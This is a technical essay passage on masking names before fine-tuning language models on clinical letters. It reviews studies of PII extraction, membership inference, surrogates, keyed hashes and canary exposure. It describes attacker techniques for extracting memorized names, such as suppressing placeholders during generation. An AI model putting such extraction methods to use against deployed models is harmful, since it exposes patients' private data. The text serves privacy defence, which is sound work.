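Anyone masking names must decide whether to include those of fictional and historical people. Sherlock Holmes has no privacy to protect, and masking "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" removes medical information. The Privacy Filter's name label covers only private people. But a patient may be called Jane Austen, and a detector that skips famous names could leave her name unmasked in her letters.

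The Privacy Filter's recall also varies by language. In a test with a clue before each item, it found 96 percent of personal information of all kinds in English, and between 72 and 82 percent in eleven other languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Russian. The same masking may therefore give less protection to patients whose names follow less familiar conventions.

### Five hundred names left behind

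Suppose the clinic's letters mention names 50,000 times and the detector has a recall of 99 percent. It finds 49,500 mentions and misses 500. If its precision is 69 percent, which Furukawa and Oprea measured for Presidio on names, it also masks about 22,000 stretches of text that aren't names.

The 500 missed mentions could be spread across many people or few. Suppose there are 5,000 patients with ten mentions each. If the detector misses mentions at random, about 478 patients still have a real name in the data, nearly all of them just once. If it never recognizes the surnames of 50 particular patients, all ten mentions of each remain. Recall is 99 percent in both cases, but the risk of extraction is much higher in the second, since repetition made the planted codes and email addresses in earlier experiments far easier to recover.

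Real detectors probably fall between the two cases. They miss uncommon names more often, so the names they leave are likely to include a disproportionate number of surnames like Ostrivander, which also leave the most loss for the model to remove by memorizing. The missed names may not always be the most easily memorized, because the evidence on rare names is mixed and the surrounding text also affects memorization. Detectors also miss names for reasons other than rarity. Three of the four names that Mistral 7B missed belonged to medical staff, and a doctor's name may recur in hundreds of letters.

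The placeholders offer some protection. In the masked letters, [NAME] nearly always follows "we saw Ms". A model that learns this pattern gives real surnames a combined probability of about 1 percent there, so it will rarely output one in ordinary use. Someone who can block the placeholder during generation, or compute the probability of a suspected name, can get around this protection.

Once the detector has found a name anywhere in a patient's file, a program searches the rest of the file for the same name, which removes many of the scattered misses. This doesn't help with a surname that the detector never recognizes, but searching for the names in the patient register does. The clinic should also measure recall by person, as the share of people whose every mention is masked.

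### Testing masking before fine-tuning

Much of the later work builds on Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), who compared masking with privacy-preserving training in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the energy company Enron, and Yelp reviews of healthcare facilities. The court data had 118,161 records with 16,133 different names, which appeared an average of 4.7 times each.

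The researchers masked the data by running two taggers, Flair and Presidio, and replacing everything these marked with [MASK]. The taggers covered 21 kinds of information, including names, dates, organizations and quantities. The researchers also trained models with DP-SGD, which limits the influence of any single record by clipping the change it makes to the weights and adding random noise. They set ε, the number that controls the strength of this limit, to 8, where lower values are stricter.

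They tried three attacks:

- **Extraction.** The attacker knows nothing about the data. The model generates about 4 million tokens from an empty prompt, and a tagger collects the names. Names that also turned up in 13 million tokens from the untuned model don't count.
- **Reconstruction.** The attacker has a masked sentence and wants one missing name. Another model fills any other gaps, the target model generates candidate names, and the attacker picks the one that gives the full sentence the lowest perplexity.
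- **Inference.** The attacker has the masked sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right name, and ranks them in the same way.

They also tested membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given sentence was in the training data. Its score is the chance that a training sentence ranks above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for GPT-2 Large on the court cases:

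| Measure | No defence | DP-SGD | Masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training names extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extracted names that were real | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct reconstructions | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct inferences from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Test perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Without a defence, the attacks also worked on the other datasets, but less well. Inference from 100 candidates succeeded 50 percent of the time on the emails and 28 percent on the reviews. Larger models generally leaked more. A name that appeared twice as often in the data also leaked about twice as often.

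DP-SGD did not stop all leaks because it limits the influence of any single record, and a name can appear in many records. Models trained with it never output a name that occurred only once, while undefended models sometimes did. After masking, attempts to infer a name were right 1 percent of the time, the same as guessing among 100 names. Membership inference still worked fairly well, so the model had retained something about the sentences around the masks.

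The zeros for masking are weaker evidence than they look, because Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to mask the training data, to list the real names in it and to find names in the output. If the taggers don't recognize Ostrivander, her name stays in the training data but is missing from the list, and a model that outputs it appears not to leak. The test can catch only names that the taggers recognized in one place and missed in another. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this problem, cite an earlier benchmark on which detectors found between 77 and 93 percent of personal information, and conclude that masking cannot fully prevent leaks.

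The rise in perplexity from 9 to 16 likewise overstates how much masking names hurts performance, since the taggers also removed 20 other kinds of information. Most of the rise seems to come from the missing details, because perplexity was already 14 when Lukas and colleagues trained on the original text and masked only the model's output.

### Later tests

Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, repeated the extraction attack on the court cases with three sizes of GPT-2 and three newer models from the Llama and Qwen families, and found that the newer models leak too. Without a defence, the attack recovered between 3 and 11 percent of the names, locations and mentions of race in the training data, and 39 to 61 percent of what it collected was actually in that data. DP-SGD raised perplexity more than in the earlier study, to between 1.5 and 7.9 times that of the undefended models.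 As before, the same tool was used both to mask names and to count leaks, so a name it missed when masking could also be missed in the count. The tool was Flair, which they estimated to be about 86 percent accurate.

Furukawa and Oprea avoided part of this problem by inserting invented personal details into real medical and legal questions, so they knew exactly what Presidio should have found. Masking before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B raised perplexity only slightly, from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal data. The harm was easier to see in tasks that needed personal details, such as editing a patient's email to her doctor. On these tasks, the model trained on masked text left placeholders in 36 percent of its medical answers and 15 percent of its legal ones.

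They also showed that a masked record can help an attacker if the model was trained on the original. Given a patient's name and her record with the personal details removed, the attack's first 50 guesses included her city 22.6 percent of the time, up from 8.0 percent before fine-tuning. For dates of birth, the attack succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. A clinic that shares masked letters should not assume that an older model, fine-tuned on the unmasked ones, is still safe to offer.

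### When removing one person's data exposes another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that the risks from leftover names depend on each other. They studied email addresses, which often contain names. In their main experiments, they inserted each address once into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of web text and counted the training addresses in its output.

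To test the effect of adding data, researchers trained ten models on the same text, with 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of the addresses included. The model trained with half of the addresses output 57, and the model trained with all of them output 283. Adding addresses also made those already in the data easier to extract. The model trained with all the addresses output those in the first tenth more than seven times as often as the model trained with only that tenth.

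Borkar and colleagues deleted every address that the model had output, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts, which then produced new addresses. It took four rounds before the prompts produced none. The new addresses already had low perplexity in the first model, so they had been close to extraction. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs did not explain this, because models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer.

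Overlap between names explains part of the interaction. Some addresses became extractable only later in training, after the model saw other text with similar names. Borkar and colleagues took 177 such addresses, removed text that shared a name with them from the later training data, and repeated that stage of training. Only 10 of the addresses could still be extracted.

For the clinic, this suggests that thorough masking also protects the names it misses. If the clinic masks 49,500 of 50,000 mentions, few similar names remain to help the model reproduce the other 500. The benefit is smaller if the missed mentions resemble each other, for example if a detector misses a surname shared by a whole family, or if the clinic masks names in the text but leaves them in email addresses. These inferences come from addresses that appeared once in unrelated text, and names in letters may behave differently.

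Masking only the names that leaked in a test is much riskier. Other names may leak after the clinic retrains the model, so the clinic has to repeat the test after every round of removals, preferably with new prompts.

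## What to put in place of a name

Once the detector has marked the names in a letter, a program has to put something in their place or close the gap. Here are two more invented sentences from the clinic, with three mentions of two people:

> We saw Ms Ostrivander again because the rash had spread. Dr Vellacott has given Ms Ostrivander a milder ointment.

A masking program could turn them into any of these:

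| Scheme | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Deletion | We saw Ms again because the rash had spread. Dr has given Ms a milder ointment. |
| Single placeholder | We saw Ms [NAME] again because the rash had spread. Dr [NAME] has given Ms [NAME] a milder ointment. |
| Numbered placeholders | We saw Ms [PERSON_1] again because the rash had spread. Dr [PERSON_2] has given Ms [PERSON_1] a milder ointment. |
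| Consistent pseudonym | We saw Ms Keller again because the rash had spread. Dr Marsh has given Ms Keller a milder ointment. |
| Fresh surrogate at each mention | We saw Ms Keller again because the rash had spread. Dr Marsh has given Ms Osei a milder ointment. |
| Keyed hash | We saw Ms [PERSON_3fa91c07] again because the rash had spread. Dr [PERSON_b2046ed8] has given Ms [PERSON_3fa91c07] a milder ointment. |

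None of these contains a real name, and all of them keep the rash and the ointment. They differ in what the model can learn where the names were.

### What the model can still learn

When the loss is computed with natural logarithms, it is in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 28 bits for a surname held by only one person equal 19.4 nats.

Deletion leaves no name to predict, but the model learns that "again" can directly follow "Ms" and will write sentences like that itself. The text also gives less information about who did what. The titles still distinguish the doctor from the patient here, but a letter about two sisters would become hard to follow.

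If every letter has the same placeholder, the model soon learns to predict it almost perfectly. When the model gives [NAME] a probability of 99 percent after "Ms", the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Further training can barely reduce the loss at that position, so it doesn't teach the model to link the letter to a particular name. However, the model also learns to write the placeholder in its own output. *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (2023) reports that BLOOM, a large multilingual model, produced tags indicating that someone had removed personal information.

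Numbered placeholders also show which mentions refer to the same person. If the numbers restart in each letter, the first person is always [PERSON_1] and the next new one is [PERSON_2], so the model only has to predict which person comes next. When two people are equally likely, the loss on that prediction is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. It is usually lower because the title or the sense of the sentence indicates who is meant. But if the numbering runs through the whole dataset, so that Ostrivander is [PERSON_4071] in all her letters, the tag works like a consistent pseudonym.

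A consistent pseudonym adds more loss. Suppose the program draws it from 1,000 equally likely surnames. At the first mention in a letter, the best a model can do without having memorized the letter is to give each surname a probability of 1/1000, for a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. At the second mention, it can copy the surname from the first, so the loss is close to zero.

The model can also reduce those 6.9 nats by memorizing. If the patient is Ms Keller in all ten of her letters, three epochs of training pair Keller with the rash, the hand and the ointment thirty times. The model can store these facts under Keller just as it would have stored them under Ostrivander. Asking about Ostrivander then reveals none of them, but someone who finds out that she is Keller, from the clinic's replacement table or from one letter in which the detector missed a mention, may get them all. Drawing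 a new pseudonym for each letter breaks the link between letters and leaves each letter just as readable.

When the program draws a fresh surrogate at every mention, copying doesn't help either. If the model gives the $i$-th of the 1,000 names a probability of $q_i$, its average loss over the possible draws is

$$-\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\ln q_i \;\ge\; \ln 1000 \approx 6.9 \text{ nats}.$$

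The two sides are equal when every name has the same probability. Training cannot bring the average on new draws below 6.9 nats.

The floor of 6.9 nats holds only on new draws. A program normally replaces the names once, before training starts, so every epoch uses the same text. From the second epoch on, the model can memorize that "Osei" comes before "a milder ointment". Wang and colleagues' model, which picked the right unusual substitute 96 percent of the time after fine-tuning, had evidently done something like this. Memorizing "Osei" reveals no real name, but a clinic that wants to keep the floor at 6.9 nats throughout training has to redraw the surrogates before each epoch.

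The floor also depends on how many names are in the pool. With eight names it is only ln 8, or 2.1 nats. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, had this problem when they used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to generate the surrogates. Their prompt contained three examples, each pairing a real value with a fake one. With fixed examples, the model replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with the same "Alice Johnson", which it had copied from the prompt. They then chose the examples for each name from a pool of four to eight in what appeared to be that name's language. The surrogates became more suitable, but the model still copied many of them from the small pool. Drawing names at random from a long list is faster and gives more variety.

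A keyed hash is a code that a program computes from the name and a secret key. Here the code is cut to eight hexadecimal digits. The same name always gives the same code under the same key. Without a key, anyone could run the 6.3 million American surnames through the hash function and look for a matching code. The hash depends on the spelling, so two patients called Smith share a code. If a letter misspells a patient's name as "Ostrivandr", the name gets a different code there than in the rest of her file.

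A code of eight hexadecimal digits has $2^{32}$ possible values, so its first mention in a letter can add 22.2 nats to the loss. That is more than a surname held by only one person would add, so memorizing the code reduces the loss more. The code is meaningless, but like the name Keller, it can connect all the facts about one patient.

A model that knows the masking scheme but has not memorized the letter would have roughly the following losses, in nats, on the two sentences above. The first row assumes that each surname belongs to only one person.

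| Scheme | Patient, first mention | Doctor | Patient, second mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 19.4 | 19.4 | near 0 |
| Single or numbered placeholders | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Consistent pseudonym, 1,000 names | 6.9 | 6.9 | near 0 |
| Fresh surrogates, 1,000 names | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Keyed hash | 22.2 | 22.2 | near 0 |

### Tags and invented names compared

The arithmetic shows how much a model can gain by memorizing a substitute, but not how many real names it still reproduces. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, measured this for personal names by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on three versions of 5,000 synthetic records. One version kept the original text, another replaced everything that the tagger Flair recognized with the same mask tag, and the third replaced it with invented pseudo-words, such as "Tavomi" for "Parker".

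They drew 10,240 samples from each model and counted the names in them that occurred in the original records but not in samples from the untuned model. They also hid a name in each of 301 records and had the model choose it from 50 candidates, where random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time.

| Training text | Real names extracted | Right name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 474 | 40.86% |
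| Mask tag | 56 | 5.32% |
| Pseudo-words | 0 | 3.65% |

Both kinds of masking clearly work, but the comparison between them is unfair. The masked version still contained whatever names Flair missed. For the pseudo-words, Shaaban and Elmahallawy used the dataset's own labels, which avoided detector errors. They also added a term to the pseudo-word model's training loss to discourage it from relying on the names. And they rejected any pseudo-word that matched a real value in the data, so a model that has learned to write names like Tavomi will hardly ever write one that counts as a leak. The 56 names probably reflect what Flair missed.

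In a smaller experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, Shaaban and Elmahallawy compared pseudo-words with realistic values from Faker, a widely used program for generating fake data. The model chose the right name 1.33 percent of the time after training on pseudo-words and 2.99 percent after training on Faker's values. A hybrid version reached 4.32 percent. They conclude that realistic surrogates make the model leak more.

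I don't think the numbers support that. They come to 4, 9 and 13 right answers out of 301, and guessing would give about 6.

The hybrid version scored highest, but it also used pseudo-words for names and used realistic values only for things like dates. Realistic names therefore cannot explain its score, and this experiment gives a clinic no good reason to avoid pseudo-words.

### Keeping one real copy of each address

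Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, tested a scheme that keeps the first occurrence of each email address and replaces all later ones. They used 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, with 24,480 different addresses. The most frequent address occurred 879 times, while most occurred once or twice.

Their program replaces an email address by splitting it into first name, last name and domain, keeping one part at random and drawing the other two from lists. It creates a fresh surrogate each time the address appears, so "kay.mann@enron.com" might become "bob.mann@yahoo.org" in one place and something else in the next.

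Joshi and Smith fine-tuned GPT-2 XL for three epochs on this version, on the original emails, and on a deduplicated version without the headers that contained repeated addresses. At each of 30 checkpoints, they prompted the model with 16,000 pieces of ordinary web text, let it continue with the most probable tokens, and counted the original addresses in its output. The table gives the average number of addresses over the checkpoints, converted from rates.

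| Training data | Addresses extracted | Number out of 24,480 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.308% | about 75 | 6.432 |
| Later occurrences replaced | 0.049% | about 12 | 6.798 |
| Repeated headers removed | 0.084% | about 21 | 7.963 |

By these figures, replacement cut extraction by 84 percent. Joshi and Smith's main figure is 80.81 percent, perhaps because they averaged the reductions at each checkpoint instead of comparing the two averages. At the last checkpoint, the reduction was 87.62 percent. They repeated the experiment on GPT-Neo 1.3B and got an average reduction of 80.42 percent.

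Perplexity rose by a little under 6 percent. Joshi and Smith say in one place that they measured this on held-out Enron emails, and in another that they used WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia text. An appendix lists a baseline perplexity of 6.432 for Enron and 605.23 for WikiText2, which shows that the rise was measured on the Enron emails. The small rise therefore applies to emails like those in the training data, and the test set had only 100 of them. On WikiText2, perplexity fell slightly after replacement and further after deduplication.

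The reduction is large, but the scheme protects people very unevenly. It left the first occurrence of each address unchanged, so all 24,480 real addresses were still in the training data. These first occurrences were roughly 40 percent of the total, since the emails contained about six addresses each, or 60,000 in all. An address that had occurred 879 times now occurred once, while one that had occurred only once got no protection. In the clinic's letters, the first "Ostrivander" would remain, and the model would see it three times over three epochs.

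The count also misses partial leaks, because it includes only complete original addresses. If the program keeps the last name in a third of replacements, about 290 of the substitutes for an address like Kay Mann's, which occurred 879 times, would still contain "mann". A model that outputs "bob.mann@yahoo.org" has revealed a real surname, but the extraction rate does not change. The lists of first and last names also come from real addresses. Borkar and colleagues found that text with similar names can make an address easier to extract, which is another reason to take the substitutes from a different source.

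Joshi and Smith did not train a model for comparison with the first occurrences also replaced, so we can't tell from their results what keeping the real addresses gained. They wanted to preserve the addresses for later use, but a clinic that only needs its model to write letters has little reason to keep them. Their prompts were also unrelated to the emails, and someone who knew the beginning of a real email might extract more.

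### Keyed hashes on network identifiers

Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, tested keyed hashes on data about computer networks. CSIRTs, teams that respond to computer security incidents, keep records containing network addresses, device names and other identifiers that an attacker could use. The study includes no personal names, but it is one of the few to test whether a model memorizes the substitute instead of the original.

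The researchers generated synthetic records modeled on vulnerability scans from a Brazilian response team. They planted 20 canary identifiers ten times each among 3,000 of these records and fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters for three epochs. They then ranked each canary among 100 similar variants, such as other addresses on the same network, and computed its exposure. In a second set of runs, a program replaced all identifiers in the structured fields with hashes before training. The researchers measured these models' exposure of both the original identifiers and the hashes.

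These are the average exposures in bits, without any other protection:

| Model | Original identifier, trained on originals | Original identifier, trained on hashes | Hash, trained on hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.39 | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.36 | 2.60 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.87 | 2.16 | 0.99 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 3.60 | 1.40 | 1.55 |

Hashing lowered the exposure of the original identifiers by 40 to 61 percent. Kapelinski and Kreutz compare the remaining exposure with a chance level of about 1 bit, but that is the median for random guessing, and their figures are means. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that random guessing gives a mean of about 1.44 bits, because a few canaries rank near the top by luck and raise the average. With 100 variants, the exact mean is 1.40 bits.

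Against that baseline, exposure is at chance for Gemma and VaultGemma, so hashing removed all the measurable memorization in those two models. It removed about 78 percent of the exposure above chance for Llama and 60 percent for Qwen3.

It seems odd that anything remained on those two models, since the program had removed the identifiers. One possible source is the free text, because Kapelinski and Kreutz did not mask the fields that describe each vulnerability and its solution. The model would have trained on any device name that also occurred there. But the descriptions in the synthetic records came from a public database of vulnerabilities, which is unlikely to contain the planted names.

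A more likely explanation is that the models preferred some of the canaries to their variants before any fine-tuning. Two of the identifiers given as examples are "203.0.113.42" and a server name containing "042", and people pick the number 42 unusually often. Qwen3's exposure was also similar after training on hashes (2.60 bits) and on the originals with DP-SGD (2.60 and 2.51 bits), which suggests that much of it does not come from what the model saw in fine-tuning. Computing the exposure on the untuned models would settle the question, but Kapelinski and Kreutz do not report it.

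The average exposure of the hashes themselves stayed near chance, between 0.88 and 1.63 bits across all four models and four training setups. This is surprising, because each planted hash appeared thirty times in training, and Tan, Du and Feng's adapter stored most of a random eight-digit code after fewer repetitions. The test may partly explain the result, since a model that has tied a code to one record may give it a high probability only after text from that record. It would therefore be unwise to assume that models can't memorize hashes, though a memorized hash doesn't reveal the name without the key.

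The same study suggests that comparisons of defences can mislead when the number of training updates differs. Kapelinski and Kreutz trained on the original identifiers with a typical DP-SGD setup of 4-bit weights and batches of 32 records instead of 4, but without DP-SGD itself, and exposure fell by 36 to 66 percent. Adding DP-SGD brought no significant further reduction. With the larger batches, however, three epochs took about 300 optimizer updates instead of 2,400. Stopping ordinary training after about 300 updates achieved between 66 and 132 percent of the same reduction, and 100 percent on average.

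That control also reduces how much of the data the model sees. After 300 updates with batches of 4, the model has seen only 1,200 of the 3,200 records, so it has seen each canary about four times rather than thirty. Another experiment avoids this problem by using batches of 32 at normal precision for all three epochs. It reproduced 93 to 100 percent of the reduction on three models, but only about 40 percent on VaultGemma. Fewer updates therefore seem to explain most of the apparent gain on three of the four models. The comparison between hashes and originals is not affected, because both used the same batches and number of updates.

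### Hiding the names that the detector missed

The clinic can replace only the names that the detector finds, whichever substitute it chooses. Sadani and Kumar masked 100 synthetic documents with tags, with values from Faker and with surrogates from their small language model. With each substitute, an average of 24.9 percent of the real values remained in a document. The choice of substitute can, however, affect whether anyone recognizes the values that remain.

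Replacing names with realistic surrogates helps hide any real names that the system misses. In "Ms [NAME] came with her sister, Ms Ostrivander", the real name is obvious, but if the letter reads "Ms Keller came with her sister, Ms Ostrivander", a reader can't easily tell which name is real. Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) proposed using surrogates for this reason in *Hiding in plain sight*. An automated system replaced the identifiers it found in 31 oncology notes and 50 family practice notes, and two trained chart abstractors and an informaticist read the result. The surrogates effectively concealed about 90 percent of the identifiers that the system had missed.

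If readers can recognize only a tenth of the missed identifiers, a recall of 94 percent becomes an effective rate of 99.4 percent, and a recall of 98 percent becomes 99.8 percent. Carrell and colleagues use this calculation to estimate an effective rate above 99 percent for existing systems. They describe the experiment as a pilot and call for larger tests.

Later work was less encouraging. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, cite studies in which surrogates hid about 70 percent of missed identifiers from human readers, and in which a machine-learning attack could expose two thirds of them. The attacker trains a detector on the masked notes to imitate the one the hospital used. Names that the imitation fails to mark are likely to be ones the original missed too.

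Osborne and colleagues also point out a weakness of consistent pseudonyms. If a letter calls the patient Ms Keller nine times and Ms Ostrivander once, a reader who knows how the program works can tell that Ostrivander is the real name and that the detector missed it. If each mention gets a new surrogate, the letter contains ten different names and the real one doesn't stand out. Their scheme repeats the previous surrogate half the time and otherwise draws a new one. Some invented names therefore occur several times, which also hides a real name that the detector missed more than once.

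They simulated missed identifiers in 3,617 hospital documents and counted a leak whenever a real value occurred more often than the most repeated surrogate. For consistent pseudonyms, any miss counted as a leak. When the detector missed one identifier in a thousand, 27.1 percent of documents leaked with consistent pseudonyms and 0.1 percent with the new scheme. With many more misses, the figures were 94.2 and 57.7 percent. These figures come from the counting rule, not from testing whether readers could find the names. The drawback of the new scheme is that the patient's name keeps changing within a letter, and a model trained on such letters may learn to write that way. With a pool of 1,000 names, repeating a name half the time lowers the minimum loss on later mentions from 6.9 nats to about 4.1.

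The argument so far concerns people who read the masked text, but the clinic may release only the model. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* extends the argument to word embeddings, a simple kind of trained model that represents words as lists of numbers learned from text. It recommends replacing names rather than removing them, partly to protect against an attack on embeddings.

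If a language model was trained on placeholders, an attacker can block the placeholder during generation and suspect that almost any name the model then outputs is a real one that the masking missed. With surrogates, the attacker has no single token to block, and a missed name is one among a thousand or more. Nobody seems to have tested how well surrogates protect missed names in a fine-tuned language model.

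Surrogates hide the remaining real names less well if an attacker can guess the list they come from. A program like Faker is public, so anyone can collect the names it generates and discard them from the model's output. If the clinic's 50,000 mentions are filled from a pool of 1,000 names, each surrogate also appears about 50 times, and a rare real surname that appears once stands out. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a hospital system that matches surrogates to the gender of the original name but not its ethnicity. Detectors tend to miss uncommon names, so the real names that remain may be the ones that look out of place among common surrogates. A long private list with many rare surnames from different languages would hide Ostrivander better.

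## Masking names in the prompt, in the answer or only in the loss

So far, the clinic has trained its model on whole letters, with every token counting towards the loss. Many organizations instead fine-tune on pairs, each made up of an input and a target that the model learns to write. For example, the clinic might pair a doctor's rough notes with the finished letter.

If the input is $x$ and the target has tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the usual loss is

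$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss is summed over the target only. The input still affects training, because the model reads it before every prediction, but training does not reward the model for reproducing the input.

A name can therefore be in the prompt, the answer, both or neither. The right-hand column gives the loss on the name for a model that can copy from its input and has not memorized anything, assuming only one person is called Ostrivander.

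| Where the name is | Notes (input) | Letter (target) | Loss on the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Ostrivander, rash L hand worse | We saw Ms Ostrivander again because the rash had spread. | near 0 |
| Neither | [NAME], rash L hand worse | We saw Ms [NAME] again because the rash had spread. | near 0 |
| Input only | Ostrivander, rash L hand worse | We saw Ms [NAME] again because the rash had spread. | near 0 |
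| Target only | [NAME], rash L hand worse | We saw Ms Ostrivander again because the rash had spread. | 28 bits |

When the notes contain the name Ostrivander, the model can copy it into the letter. If the name is masked in the notes but not in the letter, the model can lower the loss only by linking the name to the detail left in the notes, the rash on the left hand.

### Copying and recall

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this difference with codes instead of names. They trained a model to read a bank customer's question and write a short structured answer giving its topic. They added an invented customer name and a four-digit reference to 64 questions and to the matching target answers. In one version of the data, the input showed the reference. In the other, "[redacted]" replaced the reference in the input but not in the target. After training, they hid the reference in the input and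 ranked the correct one among all 10,000 possibilities.

When GPT-OSS-20B trained with the references visible, their median exposure after 64 appearances was 1.18 bits, which is about chance level. A model that never trained on the references scored 0.98. When GPT-OSS-20B trained with the references hidden, the median was 3.95 bits after four appearances and 8.90 after eight, and reached the maximum of 13.29 by sixteen.

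The models trained on visible references had still learned to write them, by copying them from the input. They gave the right reference whenever the input showed it, and when the researchers swapped in a different one, the models wrote the new one every time. Once a model copies reliably, its loss on the reference is close to zero, so memorizing the reference would barely lower the loss further, however often the reference appears.

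The result held on other tasks, including answering questions about financial tables and a test of vision-language models, which read images as well as text. These models had to type a code from a screenshot into a search field, and in the hidden version a patch covered the code. The codes had a three-letter prefix followed by eight letters and digits, so the effect isn't limited to four-digit numbers.

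| Model and task | Median exposure, code visible in training | Code hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | 1.18 bits after 64 appearances | ceiling (13.29) by 16 |
| Qwen3-14B, financial tables | 0.87 bits after 512 appearances | ceiling (13.29) by 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 bits after 128 appearances | ceiling (14.29) by 4 |

Three other vision-language models followed the same pattern and reached the ceiling after 4 to 16 appearances. After 128 appearances, all four models wrote every code correctly from a covered screenshot if they had trained on covered screenshots, and none if they had trained on visible codes.

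Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried inputs that contained the code in another form, such as a string of 14 binary digits. Exposure with the code hidden was then usually between the two extremes. More worryingly, after 64 appearances, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B gave the right code for all 64 binary strings in their training data but for none of 256 new ones. They had mostly memorized the pairs of strings and codes without learning the rule for converting them.

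Something similar could happen if a clinic replaces the names in its notes with consistent pseudonyms but keeps the real names in its letters. A patient would then be called Keller in the notes and Ostrivander in the letter. No rule connects the two names, so the model can only memorize the pair, and anyone who later enters notes about Keller might get a letter about Ostrivander.

### Timing and the other secrets in the data

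The number of appearances is not enough to predict memorization. On the bank questions, Schwarzschild and colleagues put all eight appearances of each hidden reference in the first, middle or last fifth of training. With a constant learning rate, the median exposures were 3.68, 8.74 and 13.29 bits, so late appearances left the strongest trace. With a learning rate that fell towards zero along a cosine curve, they were 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32. Late examples then hardly change the weights. (The second setup also started from a higher learning rate, so the shape of the curve may not explain the whole difference.)

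A secret's exposure also depends on the other secrets in the data. When the researchers added codes repeated 8 or 16 times to the screenshot data, the median exposure of codes that appeared only once rose from 4.11 to 6.99 bits on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The added examples replaced ordinary ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated codes.

A further experiment, on rewriting emails with Qwen3-4B, suggests why this happens. The researchers kept one group of 64 hidden codes fixed and added a second group. Each code in both groups appeared eight times. Moving the second group from just after the first to just before it raised the exposure of 86 percent of the codes in the first group, by a median of 4.77 bits. In a single run that replaced the second group with 512 codes appearing once each, exposure did not rise, so seeing the format isn't enough by itself. Perhaps a model that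 has already had to recall some codes becomes better at memorizing the next ones, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

### What this implies for names

The results suggest that masking names in the prompts but not in the answers can make the remaining names easier to extract than masking nothing, because the model can no longer copy them from the prompt and has to recall them instead. This is an inference, because the secrets were codes rather than names. The invented customer names stayed visible in the input in every version, and nobody measured whether the models memorized them. Names are also easier to guess than random digits, and an email address in the notes may reveal a name even after masking.

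Half-masked pairs can occur unintentionally. A clinic might mask names in the notes but not in the letters because it wants the model to write complete letters. Every letter in its training set would then require the model to recall names, and if hidden names behave like hidden codes, each could make the others easier to memorize.

Detection errors also produce such pairs. In a test on short sentences, the OpenAI Privacy Filter found 99.4 percent of names that followed a clue and 88.5 percent of names with no clue before them. Suppose the first rate applies to letters, where "Dear Ms" precedes the name, and the second to hurried notes, and that errors in the two are independent. In 10,000 pairs, the filter would then miss the name in 60 letters. In about 53 of those pairs, it would have removed the name from the notes, so the model could not copy it from there.

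With little extra work, a program can treat each pair as one document and search both parts for any name that the detector found in either. In this example, it would catch those 53 names. The other seven would remain in both parts, where the model can copy them. If the detector never recognizes a particular surname, its errors in the two parts are not independent, and it will miss more names in both.

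Leaving every name in both the notes and the letter may therefore be less dangerous than it looks, and it lets the model write the right name in the letter. But Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure as a general guarantee of privacy. The lower risk also depends on leaving the notes out of the loss. If the loss includes them, the model has to predict the first "Ostrivander" with no earlier mention to copy.

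### Names that appear only in the input

Szep and colleagues studied the case in which the input contains names and the target does not. They used three datasets:

- about 30,000 invented financial documents in seven languages, which the model had to classify;
- 2,553 German pathology reports, from which it extracted details of tumours;
- the 26,306 German discharge summaries, for which it wrote the follow-up plan.

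The researchers masked any names in the follow-up plans. They fine-tuned each model for 10 to 25 epochs, then prompted it with the 50 tokens before a name in the training data. In a second version of the test, the prompt also included the name's first letter.

The table below gives the number of names output for the discharge summaries before and after fine-tuning. The last column counts any name from the data, even if it doesn't fit the context.

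| Model | Right name | Right name, first letter given | Any name from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 → 1 | 25 → 91 | 1,940 → 1,604 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 → 3 | 16 → 21 | 1,406 → 1,539 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 → 7 | 15 → 47 | 3,272 → 9,185 |
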